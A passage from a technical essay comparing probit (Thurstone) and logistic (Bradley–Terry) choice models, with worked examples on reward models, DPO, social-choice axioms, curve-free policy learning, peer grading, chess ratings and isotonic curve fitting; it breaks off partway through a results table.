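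For an example where the condition fails, suppose a factual error lowers an answer's score by 2.2 probit units and a clumsy sentence lowers it by 1.2. Every pair in the data differs by exactly one flaw, either a factual error or a clumsy sentence. Bradley–Terry then estimates penalties of 4.26 and 2.04 logits, the same numbers as in the reversal example. As in that example, the model wrongly scores an answer with two clumsy sentences above an answer with one factual error, although people would choose the answer with the factual error more often. The estimated ratio of the two penalties is 14% too high, and more data of this kind will not correct it.

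A table with one score per option also violates the condition, because its feature differences, +1 for one option and −1 for the other, are far from elliptical. The theorem therefore doesn't cover sparse tables.

How often real features come close enough to meeting the condition is an empirical question. Ruud conceded that his assumption was too restrictive for general use. Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, note that least squares can also get the direction of the weights wrong if the condition fails, and derive a bound on the resulting bias. Guggisberg (2018), in *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors*, is more pessimistic, writing that misspecifying a choice model usually leads to inconsistent estimates. Robust standard errors are then of little use, because they describe the uncertainty around the wrong value.

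The theorem applies to reward models at most by analogy, because it assumes fixed features, and training a reward model usually changes the features along with the weights. Even with frozen features, a developer would have to check their distribution, and a direction that is correct for the training pairs is also correct for new answers only if the score is linear in those features.

### Rankings when no model is true

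In pooled data from many people, there may be no true scores to recover. Noothigattu and colleagues mention a study that asked online workers which of two kidney patients should receive a transplant and fitted one Bradley–Terry model to all the answers. Another project, on allocating donated food, fitted a separate Thurstone model to each participant. Pooling treats a group that disagrees as one noisy person. They therefore ask whether the fitted ranking obeys rules from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences. The two models get the same results:

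| Rule | What it requires | Both models |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | If a beat b more often than it lost to b, and has more wins and fewer losses than b against every other option, a does not rank below b | Obey |
| Monotonicity | An extra win of a over b never lowers a, and never raises b, relative to any option | Obey |
| Pairwise majority consistency | If the majorities in all pairs agree with one ranking, the fit returns that ranking | Violate |
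| Separability | If two data sets each give a a higher score than b, so does the combined data set | Violate |

Monotonicity was the hardest property to prove, because one extra label can move every score. The proof requires a curve whose logarithm is concave, so it doesn't cover the robit curve.

Both models can override a majority. Suppose A beats B by 3 votes to 2, A beats C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 10 to 1. The majorities all agree with the ranking A, B, C. But Thurstone's model gives A, B and C scores of 0, 0.22 and −0.75, and Bradley–Terry gives them 0, 0.32 and −1.26, so both put B first. B's large win over C pushes their scores apart, and fitting A's narrow win over B slightly wrong lowers the likelihood only a little. Changing the curve wouldn't help, because Noothigattu and colleagues prove that for every smooth, strictly increasing curve with a strictly concave logarithm, there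 are data where the majorities agree on a ranking and the scores contradict it.

With three options and each majority drawn at random between 50% and 100%, they found that Thurstone's model failed to return the majority ranking in 17.8% of cases and Bradley–Terry in 16.6%. If all pairs are compared equally often, the exact figure for Bradley–Terry is one in six. The two models must therefore have ranked the options differently in at least about 1% of cases, though they disagree with each other much less often than with the majorities. This does not contradict the result for balanced designs, since most of these random win rates don't fit any common curve.

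Separability can fail when combining two data sets links comparisons into a chain. Suppose A beats C by 6 to 4 in both data sets, while C beats B by 100 to 1 in the first and B beats A by 100 to 1 in the second. Fitted separately, each data set puts A slightly above C. In the combined data, the large wins of C over B and B over A imply that C is far above A, which outweighs A's 12 to 8 lead in their direct comparisons. Thurstone's model then scores A, B and C at 0, 0.99 and 1.97, and Bradley–Terry also puts C above A. The reversal seems reasonable, since neither data set alone contained the whole chain. In random data with three options and each pair compared equally often, Thurstone's model violated separability for about 1.5% of pairs of data sets.

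Pareto efficiency is no longer guaranteed when the score has to be a linear function of features. Suppose three answers differ only in length, at 100, 200 and 300 words, and everyone likes the middle one best. A score that is linear in length cannot rank it first, whatever the choice curve. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that even when a linear score could respect all unanimous preferences, fitting one with a convex loss, such as that of either model, can violate some of them.

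*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) describes later work by Hollender and Kraiczy, who showed that polynomials of limited degree have the same problem. If the feature differences in the data point equally often in all directions, the fitted scores respect unanimous preferences but can still violate majority preferences. This even spread also has the elliptical symmetry that protects the weights against a wrong curve.

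Nasipuri and colleagues try to reduce the violations directly. They allow each answer's score to deviate slightly from the linear formula, and look for weights that violate few unanimous and majority preferences while keeping the deviations small. Only the linear part can score new answers. On a data set with labels from individual annotators, it violated about 16% fewer of these preferences than a linear Bradley–Terry fit. The improvement comes from changing the fitting objective, and replacing the logistic curve with a normal one would not produce it.

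### Does a label help the answer it favours?

In a table of scores, an extra win always helps the winner relative to every other option. Neural networks give a weaker guarantee, because one label changes parameters that all answers share. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, study what happens when a developer adds one comparison with a very small weight ε and retrains to the nearest minimum. To a first approximation, the margin between the chosen and rejected answers changes by

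ε × pull × gᵀH⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the margin with respect to the parameters, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, and the pull is F′(m)/F(m), as before. At a strict minimum where H is positive definite, this change is positive unless g is zero. The result covers DPO and applies equally to a Thurstone loss, whose pull is also always positive. The curve affects how far the margin moves, but not in which direction.

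The guarantee also holds for labels with full weight if the loss is convex in the parameters, as it is when the score is linear in fixed features, and there is a suitable penalty on large parameter values. It fails for some losses in use, such as IPO, which pulls each margin towards a fixed target, so an extra label can reduce a margin already above the target.

The guarantee covers only the margin between the two answers. Suppose the only feature is length, and an annotator prefers an answer of 100 words to one of 200. A training step then lowers the weight on length. The preferred answer's score falls, but the longer answer's score falls twice as far, so the margin still shifts in favor of the preferred answer.

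Bareilles and colleagues trained six Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters using DPO, and found that after individual training steps the chosen response's score sometimes fell and the rejected response's score sometimes rose. In DPO the score is based on how likely the model is to write the response, so training can make a preferred response less likely. They prove that certain conditions would prevent this, but consider those conditions very unlikely to hold for language models. The problem arises because the scores of different responses depend on the same parameters, so a probit version of DPO would have it too.

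### When the sizes of the gaps matter

The order of the scores is enough to pick the best of several answers to one prompt, but training a policy also uses the sizes of the gaps between scores. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r/β), so a larger gap in reward makes the policy favour the better answer more strongly.

Kallus shows that if the developer fixes the policy's average KL divergence from the reference policy, the policy stays the same when all rewards are multiplied by a positive constant or when a different constant is added for each prompt. Other increasing transformations can change the policy even though they preserve the order. The error in the balanced example with true scores of 0, 1 and 2 is therefore harmless, because the fitted scores of −1.73, 0 and 1.73 differ from the true ones only in origin and unit.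 With true scores of 0, 1 and 3, the fitted gaps are 1.69 and 3.88 logits. The second gap is then 2.3 times the first instead of twice as large, and no change of unit can correct that.

The distortion can be larger across prompts, since annotators normally compare only answers to the same prompt. Suppose two prompts have two answers each, with true gaps of one and three probit units. The better answers win 84.1% and 99.87% of comparisons, so Bradley–Terry estimates gaps of 1.67 and 6.61 logits, a ratio of about 4 instead of 3. If the reference policy writes both answers to each prompt equally often and β is one probit unit, the true rewards lead to a policy that writes the better answer 73% of the time on the first prompt and 95% on the second. With the fitted rewards and the same average KL divergence, the rates are about 70% and 96%, so the policy moves slightly less far from the reference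 on the first prompt and slightly further on the second.

Even if the rewards rank the answers to every prompt correctly, averaging them over prompts can reverse the order of two policies. Suppose policy X beats policy Y by 3 probit units on one prompt, and Y beats X by 0.8 units on each of four others. Y is ahead by 3.2 to 3 in total. In Bradley–Terry's units, X's advantage is 6.6 logits and Y's is four times 1.31, or 5.3, so X comes out ahead. This happens because the logistic distribution has heavier tails, so the near-certain win converts to a proportionally larger gap.

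The true average is meaningful only if one probit unit represents the same difference in quality on every prompt. The unit is the standard deviation of the error difference, which may be small for arithmetic, where annotators agree, and large for poetry, where they don't. A modest improvement in an arithmetic answer can therefore raise the average more than a large improvement in a poem, even if the assumed curve is right.

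## Do reward models and the policies trained on them change?

The most direct test would be to train one reward model twice on the same comparisons, once with a probit loss and once with a logistic loss, and compare the rewards and the resulting policies. Searches of recent preprints on language models and robot learning found no such experiment. The closest experiments keep a logistic loss and change something else, such as the training objective or the curve used to generate the labels.

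### When only the order matters

Sun and colleagues describe both a logistic and a normal model of annotators, but argue that a reward model only needs to put the answers in the correct order, whichever model of annotators is right. They assume only that an annotator picks the truly better answer with a probability that is at least one half and rises with the difference in true scores, which holds in both models. The better answer in any pair then wins more than half the time, so with unlimited data the ordering that agrees with the most labels is the true one.

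The formal guarantee for an imperfect model is much weaker than this argument suggests. For small constants ε, δ and κ, if the model agrees with at least a share 1 − δε of the labels, and annotators are accurate enough on all but a share κ of the pairs, then the model orders at least a share 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of the pairs correctly. With ε and δ both at 0.05, this guarantees the correct order for less than 75% of the pairs, even though the model has to agree with at least 99.75% of the labels. Annotators also have to be right at least 97% of the time on nearly every pair, and real labels are noisier than that.

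As an alternative to Bradley–Terry, Sun and colleagues propose a plain classifier. It sees one answer at a time, predicts whether that answer won its comparison, and uses the log odds as the score. With the usual log loss, a pair contributes

−log σ(r⁺) − log σ(−r⁻)

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the chosen and the rejected answer. The loss has no margin in it. With unlimited data, the score becomes log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)), the quantity that Pukdee and colleagues derived from independent winners and losers. If all answers to a prompt face the same kind of rivals, an answer's chance of winning rises with its true score under any choice curve. The classifier therefore gets the order right for the same reason that win totals do when every pair meets equally often.

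Sun and colleagues compared the two objectives in more than 12,000 runs, which combined six language models, two data sets, six levels of label noise and four amounts of data, among other choices. An existing reward model replaced the annotators and supplied the true scores. The label probabilities followed a logistic curve, and 5% to 38% of the labels were wrong. The new reward models were small networks, or in some cases decision trees for the classifier only, and took a numerical summary of the text as input. Each new model then picked the best of 500 answers per prompt, which depends only on how it ranks the answers, and the original reward model scored the picks.

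The classifier generally did better than Bradley–Terry, and its advantage held at every amount of data from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Because the labels were logistic, Bradley–Terry had the correct curve in every run, yet it usually did worse. This is good evidence that other features of the objective can matter more than the curve, but it doesn't show how a Thurstone loss would have done.

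Label noise also gives a rough idea of how many pairs are far enough apart for the curve to matter. Suppose the true score differences are normally distributed and the annotators follow the logistic curve. On the matched scale, the share of wrong labels then determines how lopsided the pairs are:

| Wrong labels | Standard deviation of score differences (probit units) | Pairs more than 2 units apart | Pairs more than 3 units apart |
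|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 0.4 | almost none | almost none |
| 22% | 1.2 | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 3.1 | 52% | 34% |
| 5% | 6.4 | 76% | 64% |

With 38% of labels wrong, the probit and logit curves are practically the same for every pair in the data. Most pairs move into the range where the two losses differ greatly on a label that contradicts the model's prediction when only 5% are wrong. A direct comparison would therefore be most informative on clean labels, or on clean labels mixed with deliberately wrong ones.

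Comparing answers to different prompts has a similar effect. Sun and colleagues found that such comparisons gave better reward models than comparisons within a prompt, especially when the answers to one prompt were alike. They also proved that, for normally distributed scores, the average gap between two answers' scores is at least as large across prompts as within them. If average answer quality varies as much between prompts as individual answers do within a prompt, the standard deviation of the differences grows by a factor of 1.41. In the second row of the table, the share of pairs more than two units apart would then rise from 9% to 23%.

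### Swapping the loss also changes the step size

In DPO, the swap only takes a Φ in place of σ, but it also changes how fast and how far the policy moves.

Δ is the log-probability ratio of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and the loss is −log F(βΔ), where F is the choice curve. Kruzhilov shows that for any curve, the size of the gradient with respect to Δ is β times the pull, F′/F, at βΔ. Training starts at Δ = 0, where this size is 0.5β for the logistic curve and about 0.8β for the normal curve, a ratio of √(8/π) ≈ 1.60. With plain gradient descent and the same learning rate, the first steps of the Thurstone version are therefore about 60% larger.

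The probit curve is also steeper than the logistic curve at the same β. Since Φ(βΔ) is close to σ(1.7βΔ), switching from logistic to probit at a fixed β is almost the same as keeping the logistic curve and raising β by 70%. Using Φ(βΔ/1.7) instead matches the two scales, and the initial gradients are then nearly equal, at 0.47β for probit and 0.5β for logistic.

Most developers use Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients. Kruzhilov calculates that this almost completely cancels a constant factor in the gradient for the usual values of β, between 0.01 and 0.2. Adam therefore removes the 60% increase in step size, but it does not undo the steeper curve, so the developer still has to rescale β.

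Kruzhilov's experiments all use the logistic loss, but they show how much β and the learning rate can change a policy. One series trained a language model with 4 billion parameters by plain gradient descent on a data set called HelpSteer3. The final KL divergence from the reference model was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002, but only 0.54 at β = 0.01 and close to zero at very small β. Kruzhilov explains this with the stopping rule from the discussion of correctly ordered pairs, now with β included. If training on a pair stops once the gradient drops below a tolerance τ, the logistic Δ ends up at

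log(β/τ − 1)/β

which is largest when β is about 4.6τ. For the Thurstone loss, the same rule puts the maximum at about 2.9τ. Kruzhilov estimates τ at about 0.0006 for these runs. An unscaled swap to the Thurstone loss would then push Δ about 14% further at β = 0.002, but leave it about 29% lower at β = 0.01. A researcher could find that the normal curve makes policies bolder or more timid, depending only on where β happened to be.

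The problem might not show up in the loss on held-out data. On another data set, UltraFeedback, Kruzhilov compared a run at β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001 to one with twice the β and half the learning rate. The two runs had nearly identical held-out losses, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers, differed by about 14 percentage points. An unscaled swap amounts to a 70% increase in β, which is not much less than the doubling in this comparison.

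A separate reward model trained with −log Φ(m) gives rewards in probit units, so their values are smaller than Bradley–Terry rewards by a factor of about 1.7. If a policy is then trained with the same KL penalty as before, the penalty is in effect 70% stronger, and the policy stays closer to the reference. A fair comparison would use m/1.7 in the Thurstone loss, tune the learning rate separately for each loss, and compare the policies at equal KL divergence. It would also need several training runs per loss, because the remaining difference may well be smaller than the variation between runs.

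### Simulated robots with the wrong curve

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, come closest to testing this in robot learning. They trained controllers for two simulated robots, a running HalfCheetah and a one-legged Hopper, from comparisons between recorded movements. A program labeled the comparisons from the true rewards, using either a logistic or a linear choice curve. The linear curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and is flat at both ends, so a movement that is worse by enough never wins.

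Three of the methods assume the logistic curve. Online DPO and a reward model with PPO, a standard policy-training algorithm, are familiar from language models. The third, ZPG, changes the policy slightly at random, infers from the labels how much better or worse the changed policy is, and moves the policy accordingly. Zhang and Ying's new method, Sign-SZPO, uses only the direction of the improvement and ignores its size, so it needs no curve. Neither does ES, an evolution strategy that keeps whichever policy the labels prefer. The average returns over 50 training runs were:

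| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic labels | HalfCheetah, linear labels | Hopper, logistic labels | Hopper, linear labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model with PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ES | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |

With the wrong curve, ZPG lost 22% of its return on HalfCheetah and 8% on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO lost 3% and 2%. Zhang and Ying conclude that using the wrong curve can substantially reduce performance.

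Some of the differences must have another cause, though, because ES assumes no curve, but its return still fell by 22% on Hopper and rose by a third on HalfCheetah. Changing the curve also changes how informative the labels are. With the same scale parameter, for example, the linear curve is four times as steep at zero as the logistic one. The results for the reward model matter most here, but they don't help answer the question, because the policies trained on it ended up worse than the ones they started from even when it assumed the right curve.

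Zhang and Ying attribute ZPG's losses to updates that move the policy in the right direction but by the wrong amount. They expect that with a lower learning rate ZPG could reach the same solution as Sign-SZPO, but more slowly. If so, the step-size problem again explains much of the damage.

The linear curve also differs from the logistic curve much more than the normal curve does, by up to 5.6 percentage points after the best rescaling, compared with 0.95. Both have lighter tails than the logistic, so I expect normal errors to produce a milder version of the same effect, but we can't tell from these results how much milder.

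### Learning a policy when the curve is unknown

Kallus avoids choosing between the two models by learning the policy without specifying a curve. As in DPO, a policy implies a score for every answer, up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

Let t be the difference between the best policy's log-probability ratios for two answers, which equals their true score difference divided by β. The first answer wins with probability Ψ(t), where Ψ is an unknown increasing curve that absorbs β. Econometricians call this a single-index model because the two answers affect the choice only through t.

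Labels alone are not enough to distinguish t from an increasing function of it, such as t³, because a different Ψ can give exactly the same label probabilities. But with a fixed KL limit, only a change of unit leaves the best policy the same, so identifying that policy requires ruling out the other transformations.

Three answers to the same prompt can do this. A's lead over C is A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. If some increasing function m turns the true differences into another valid set of score differences, these must add up as well:

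m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v)

The only increasing functions with this property are multiples, m(u) = au. Cubing fails, for example, because two leads of 1 would still add up to 2, while the direct lead of 2 would become 8. Kallus proves that the policy is identified if the data-generating process can produce such triples, with all three pairs comparable, for differences of every size in its range. The actual sample need not compare the same answer more than once, because the policy's parameters link similar answers. But if every prompt had only two possible answers, there would be no triples and the argument would fail.

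The theory also requires that the network can represent the best policy and that the same curve applies to every prompt. The curve differs between prompts if annotators are more consistent on some than on others, as in the example of arithmetic and poetry. Kallus also considers letting the curve vary freely between pairs, as long as two equally good answers each win half the time. In that case, one can generally learn from the labels only which answer is better, which isn't enough to determine the policy unless the score has a very simple form.

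Kallus proposes three methods. For each candidate policy, PSPO sorts the labelled pairs by t and fits the non-decreasing curve that makes the labels most probable. It then selects the policy with the highest likelihood. The selected policy converges to the best one, but Kallus gives no rate. The loss is also hard to minimise, because a small change in the policy can reorder the pairs and abruptly change the fitted curve.

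OSPO uses a smoother estimate, the share of wins among pairs with a similar t. Its advantage is that small errors in the estimated curve largely cancel, so an error of 0.1 affects the policy by an amount on the order of 0.01. But reversing every preference in the policy gives an equally good fit, because the estimated curve reverses too, so the developer has to check afterwards that higher values of t go with more wins.

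RSPO needs no estimate of the curve. It takes two labelled pairs, one in which the second answer won and one in which the first did, and tries to give the former a higher t, with t measured as the second answer's lead. In practice Kallus replaces this with a smooth loss that averages

log(1 + exp(−(mᵢ + mⱼ)))

over all combinations of two labelled pairs i and j, where m is the DPO margin with β = 1. If one margin is −2 and the other is 4, their joint term is 0.13, while ordinary DPO gives the contradicted pair a loss of 2.13. The smooth version brings a logistic function back in, so the theorem about RSPO no longer covers it.

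Learning without assuming a curve can require more data. For one fairly complex class of policies, Kallus's bound on the error falls like n^(−1/4) for OSPO and n^(−1/12) for RSPO, where n is the number of comparisons. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data for OSPO and about 4,000 times as much for RSPO. These are worst-case guarantees, and RSPO did much better in the experiments than its bound guarantees.

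### How far the tested curves are from the logistic

Kallus tested the methods on labels from a mixture of two shifted logistic curves,

½σ(4(u − s)) + ½σ(4(u + s))

where u is the true difference in reward and s is the shift. With s = 0, this is an ordinary logistic curve. One can picture a larger shift as a pool of annotators in which half add a bonus of s to one answer and half add it to the other. That is much like the pool "split in some curious way" that Thurstone warned about.

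In the synthetic experiment, a small network chose among ten actions given 20 random numbers. Each run used 1,000 labelled pairs, and Kallus repeated the experiment 1,000 times for shifts from 0 to 1.5. At the same KL divergence, all methods achieved a good average reward when the shift was 0. DPO and RSPO got worse as the shift grew, though RSPO held up better at small shifts. OSPO was the best method throughout, and PSPO's reward was lower but stayed almost level.

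A larger shift also makes the labels noisier, so even a method with the right curve should decline somewhat. But OSPO and PSPO trained on the same labels and declined little, so most of DPO's decline must come from its wrong curve. This experiment is therefore more convincing than the one with robots, where the comparison methods without a curve gave mixed results.

But the curve at s = 1.5 is nothing like a probit, as the chances of a win for the better option show:

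| Reward difference u | Logistic (s = 0) | Normal, on the matched scale | Mixture with s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 88.0% | 50.9% |
| 1.0 | 98.2% | 99.1% | 56.0% |
| 1.5 | 99.8% | 99.98% | 75.0% |
| 2.0 | 99.97% | over 99.99% | 94.0% |

The mixture is almost flat around zero, where its slope is about one-hundredth of the logistic curve's. Even when the logistic curve is rescaled to fit as well as possible, it differs from the mixture by up to 13 percentage points, more than ten times the largest gap between logistic and normal. The mixture differs from the logistic mainly in comparisons that ought to be fairly close, whereas the normal curve agrees with the logistic there and differs in the tails. DPO's decline is therefore good evidence that a badly wrong curve can harm a policy, but very weak evidence that normal errors would.

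Kallus also ran a small experiment with a language model, Qwen3-0.6B. The model wrote two answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and a larger reward model scored them and generated the labels. Kallus then trained the model with DPO and each of the three new methods, using four replications per method. As in the synthetic test, all methods did about equally well with logistic labels, and DPO fell behind as the shift grew. RSPO was the most stable of the new methods, while OSPO and PSPO were noisier than in the synthetic test.

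Several details make this result hard to interpret. The main runs took only 100 batches of four pairs, so the policy updates used at most 400 of the 5,000 pairs, and the evaluation used 64 prompts. Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively. The curve also lacked the factor of 4, and reward differences were scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so a given shift distorts the curve much less. At a shift of 1.5, a suitably rescaled logistic curve stays within 1.7 percentage points of it, less than twice the gap for the normal curve. The shift mostly changes the curve's steepness, which falls by 40% at zero and makes the labels noisier. With so few training steps, slower learning from noisier labels could explain part of DPO's decline. A run with labels from a matched probit would have been useful, and should be easy to try with Kallus's public code.

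### Reward models that learn a distribution

Some newer reward models drop the assumption that all answers have equally large errors. In the simplest version, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each answer. With independent normal errors, this is Thurstone's Case III with both quantities computed from the text.

*Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) goes further by dropping the normal shape. A network f takes a numerical summary e of the answer and a possible reward r, and the probability density of that reward is proportional to exp(f(e, r)). The distribution can therefore be skewed or have two peaks. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also treats an answer's quality as a random variable, and proves that its general framework reduces to Bradley–Terry if the difference between two qualities is logistic with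 scale 1.

A Thurstone model with a learned spread may beat a Bradley–Terry model because of the learned spread rather than the choice curve. When a label contradicts a lead of four probit units, a Thurstone model with a fixed spread has a loss of 10.4. If the network can raise the standard deviation of the error difference from 1 to 4, the lead is only one standard deviation and the loss falls to 1.8. The learned spread thus makes the model much less sensitive to surprising labels, even though its errors are still normal. A logistic model with a learned spread can reduce its loss in the same way.

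A full distribution can even represent preferences that no single score can. Suppose quality comes in grades from 1 to 5. Answer A always gets a 3. Answer B gets a 4 with probability 55% and a 1 otherwise, and answer C gets a 5 with probability 40% and a 2 otherwise. If the grades are independent, B beats A 55% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and C beats B 67% of the time. Neither a logistic nor a normal curve can reproduce this cycle from a single score per answer.

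The tests on sushi rankings and election votes had the same ambiguity, since their normal model had a separate variance for each option. To separate the two effects, one would train logistic and normal reward models on the same data, each with a fixed and with a learned spread. Comparing the two fixed-spread models would measure the effect of the curve, and comparing the fixed and learned versions of each model would measure the effect of flexibility. A learned spread may also help in ways unrelated to the fit, for example if the developer uses it to avoid answers with very uncertain rewards.

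## Do rankings of items and of language models change?

Rankings are easier to test than reward models. Each item has its own score and appears in many comparisons, so an analyst can fit both curves to the same results in seconds, without training a neural network, which could obscure the difference. Few studies report both fits, but *Methods for Ordinal Peer Grading* (Raman and Joachims, 2014) reports them for students' judgements of each other's coursework.

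### Peer grading

The data came from a university class of about 170 students, who worked on projects in 44 groups. Of these students, 148 reviewed posters, nearly seven each, and 153 reviewed final reports, about four each. They gave marks out of ten, but Raman and Joachims fitted the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models using only which of two projects a student had marked higher. They compared the fitted rankings with the staff's final grades and counted the share of pairs in the wrong order, which would be 50% for a random ranking.

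Most methods put between 20% and 30% of pairs in the wrong order, with wide margins of error. No method was significantly worse than another on the posters, but Thurstone's model did worst on the reports. The staff's grades were too noisy to establish whether such differences were real. When Raman and Joachims used some teaching assistants' grades to predict another's, 34% of the report pairs and 47.5% of the poster pairs came out in the wrong order.

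The comparison also used the same normal prior for both models' scores, with a standard deviation of 3, even though the models use different scales. That is 3 logits for Bradley–Terry but 3 probit units, or about 5.1 logits, for Thurstone, so the prior shrank the Thurstone scores much less. With about four reports per student, this difference could matter more than the shape of the curve. A fair test would have used a standard deviation of about 1.8 for Thurstone.

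Another result fits this explanation. When Raman and Joachims added 10, 50 or 100 imaginary "lazy" graders who gave random marks, the errors mostly changed little, but Thurstone's error on the reports fell, and by more than any other method's. Random marks contain no information about quality, so the original fit must have had some other problem. The random marks may have pulled the scores closer together, as a tighter prior would have done.

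The models differed much more clearly in speed. On the posters, Bradley–Terry took 0.46 seconds to fit and Thurstone took 57.9. When the fit also estimated each grader's reliability, the times were 5.6 seconds and about eight minutes. Raman and Joachims attribute the gap to looking up the normal distribution function in a table at every gradient step. Most of the gap comes from their software, because a fast library routine would remove it.

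### Chess ratings

Chess federations have used both curves for decades. Arpad Elo, whose system the United States federation adopted in 1960 and the international federation FIDE in 1970, assumed that a player's performance varies normally around the rating with a standard deviation of 200 points. The difference between two independent performances then has a standard deviation of 200√2, or about 283 points. The United States federation later switched to a logistic curve, under which a player who leads by D points has an expected score of

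1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

with a draw counting as half a win. The two curves give these expected scores:

| Lead in points | Normal | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 400 | 92.1% | 90.9% |
| 600 | 98.3% | 96.9% |
| 800 | 99.8% | 99.0% |

When two players' ratings differ by 800 points, the weaker player is expected to score about 1 point in 430 games under the normal curve and 1 in 101 under the logistic curve.

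After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant such as 20. This is a gradient step on the log-likelihood for the logistic curve but not for the normal curve, because the rule leaves out the extra weight that the probit likelihood gives to games between mismatched players. With K = 20, a player who beats an opponent rated 800 points higher therefore gains almost the same under both curves, 19.8 points with the logistic and 19.95 with the normal.

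The choice of curve has more effect on the favourite's rating. A player who beats someone rated 800 points lower gains 0.2 points under the logistic curve and 0.05 under the normal. If the favourite scores 99.0% in such games, their rating stays level on average under the logistic curve but falls by 0.15 points per game under the normal, or 15 points over 100 games. Strong players who often meet weak ones would then end up underrated under the normal curve.

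Statisticians found that weaker players score better than Elo's normal curve predicts, which supports the logistic curve. But errors in the ratings would have a similar effect, because uncertainty about a lead moves the average result towards 50%. If each rating were typically off by 138 points, players whose performances followed a normal distribution exactly would score 99.0% at a measured lead of 800 points. The same uncertainty would lower the expected score at a lead of 200 points to 72%, so checking both small and large leads could distinguish the two explanations. FIDE has kept a conversion table close to the normal curve, in which a score of 90% corresponds to a lead of 366 points, whereas the logistic curve gives 382.

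### Ratings that track their own uncertainty

Online games need ratings for new players after very few matches, so many systems also store how uncertain each rating is. In 2011 Ruby Weng and Chih-Jen Lin published simple update rules of this kind for both models, and the open-source library OpenSkill implements them. Suppose player 1 has rating μ₁ with standard deviation τ₁, player 2 has μ₂ and τ₂, and a player's performance in one game has standard deviation b. Let c² = τ₁² + τ₂² + 2b². If player 1 wins, μ₁ rises by

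(τ₁²/c) × F′(m)/F(m), with m = (μ₁ − μ₂)/c

The second factor is the pull of the result, as in the fitting of reward models.

With OpenSkill's usual starting values, every new player has a rating of 25 with a standard deviation of 8.33, and b is 4.17. After the first game, the winner's rating is 27.6 under Bradley–Terry and 29.2 under Thurstone. The Thurstone step is 60% larger because the normal curve is steeper and both rules use the same c. An unscaled swap of the DPO loss has a similar effect for the same reason.

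For established players, the two models differ more after surprising results. Suppose both players have a standard deviation of 2, and one beats an opponent rated 20 points higher. The winner gains 0.58 points under Bradley–Terry and 2.04 under Thurstone. With the scales matched, the Bradley–Terry gain would be 1.03, so about half of the Thurstone gain comes from its lighter tail. This effect doesn't show under Elo's rule, but the updates here follow the likelihood, so one upset can change the order more easily under Thurstone.

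Weng and Lin reported that their rules were about as accurate on game data as TrueSkill, Microsoft's rating system, and much faster. TrueSkill assumes normally distributed performances, but it also uses a different approximation, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the curve.

### Fitting the curve along with the scores

If neither curve is certain to be right, an analyst can estimate one from the results. In *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, Yamasaki alternates between two steps:

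1. Hold the curve fixed, starting with the logistic, and find the scores that predict the win rates with the smallest squared error.
2. Hold the scores fixed, and find the non-decreasing curve that fits the win rates best.

Statisticians call the second step isotonic regression, and a simple algorithm solves it exactly. The algorithm sorts the pairs by score difference, and wherever a larger difference comes with a lower win rate, it replaces both rates with their average. For example, if differences of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 have win rates of 60%, 80% and 70%, the last two are out of order, so the fitted curve runs through 60%, 75% and 75%, with straight lines between the points. The fit also includes each pair from both sides, so that the curve gives equal scores a win rate of 50%.

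Neither step can increase the error on the training data. But with the new curve, fitting the scores is no longer a convex problem, so the search can stop at a poor solution. Too many rounds also cause overfitting, so Yamasaki chose the number of updates by cross-validation. In most cases where the method helped, changing the curve once and keeping the original scores worked best.

The synthetic tests used a Cauchy curve, under which a player four units better than another still loses 8% of their games. Even after the best rescaling, the logistic curve differs from the Cauchy curve by up to 4.9 percentage points, about five times its largest difference from the normal curve. Its tails are lighter than the Cauchy curve's but heavier than the normal curve's. Yamasaki simulated 25 to 400 players with 1, 5 or 25 matches per pair, fitted the models to some of the pairs and predicted the rest.

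The isotonic model usually ranked the players better, as measured by Kendall's tau. With 25 players, 25 matches per pair and 90% of the pairs used for fitting, tau rose from 0.783 to 0.796. But it rose almost as much, from 0.803 to 0.815, when the true curve was logistic, so correcting a wrong curve can't explain most of the gain.

Part of it comes from declaring ties where the fitted curve is flat at 50%. Suppose a ranking gets 80 of 100 pairs right and 20 wrong, so that tau is 0.60. Now let the model call ten of these pairs ties, five that it had right and five that it had wrong. With the usual correction for ties, tau becomes

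(75 − 15)/√(90 × 100) = 0.63

although the model knows nothing new about the players. Admitting that a pair is too close to call can be useful, but a user who needs a strict order gains nothing from it.

Yamasaki then used one season each of English football (20 teams, 380 matches), American baseball (30 teams, 2,430 games) and men's tennis (457 players, 2,944 matches). Each test split the pairs at random 1,000 times. The average results were:

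| Data | Pairs used for fitting | Squared error, logistic | Squared error, isotonic | Tau, logistic | Tau, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 30% | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.305 | 0.313 |
| Football | 90% | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.410 | 0.424 |
| Baseball | 30% | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.102 | 0.106 |
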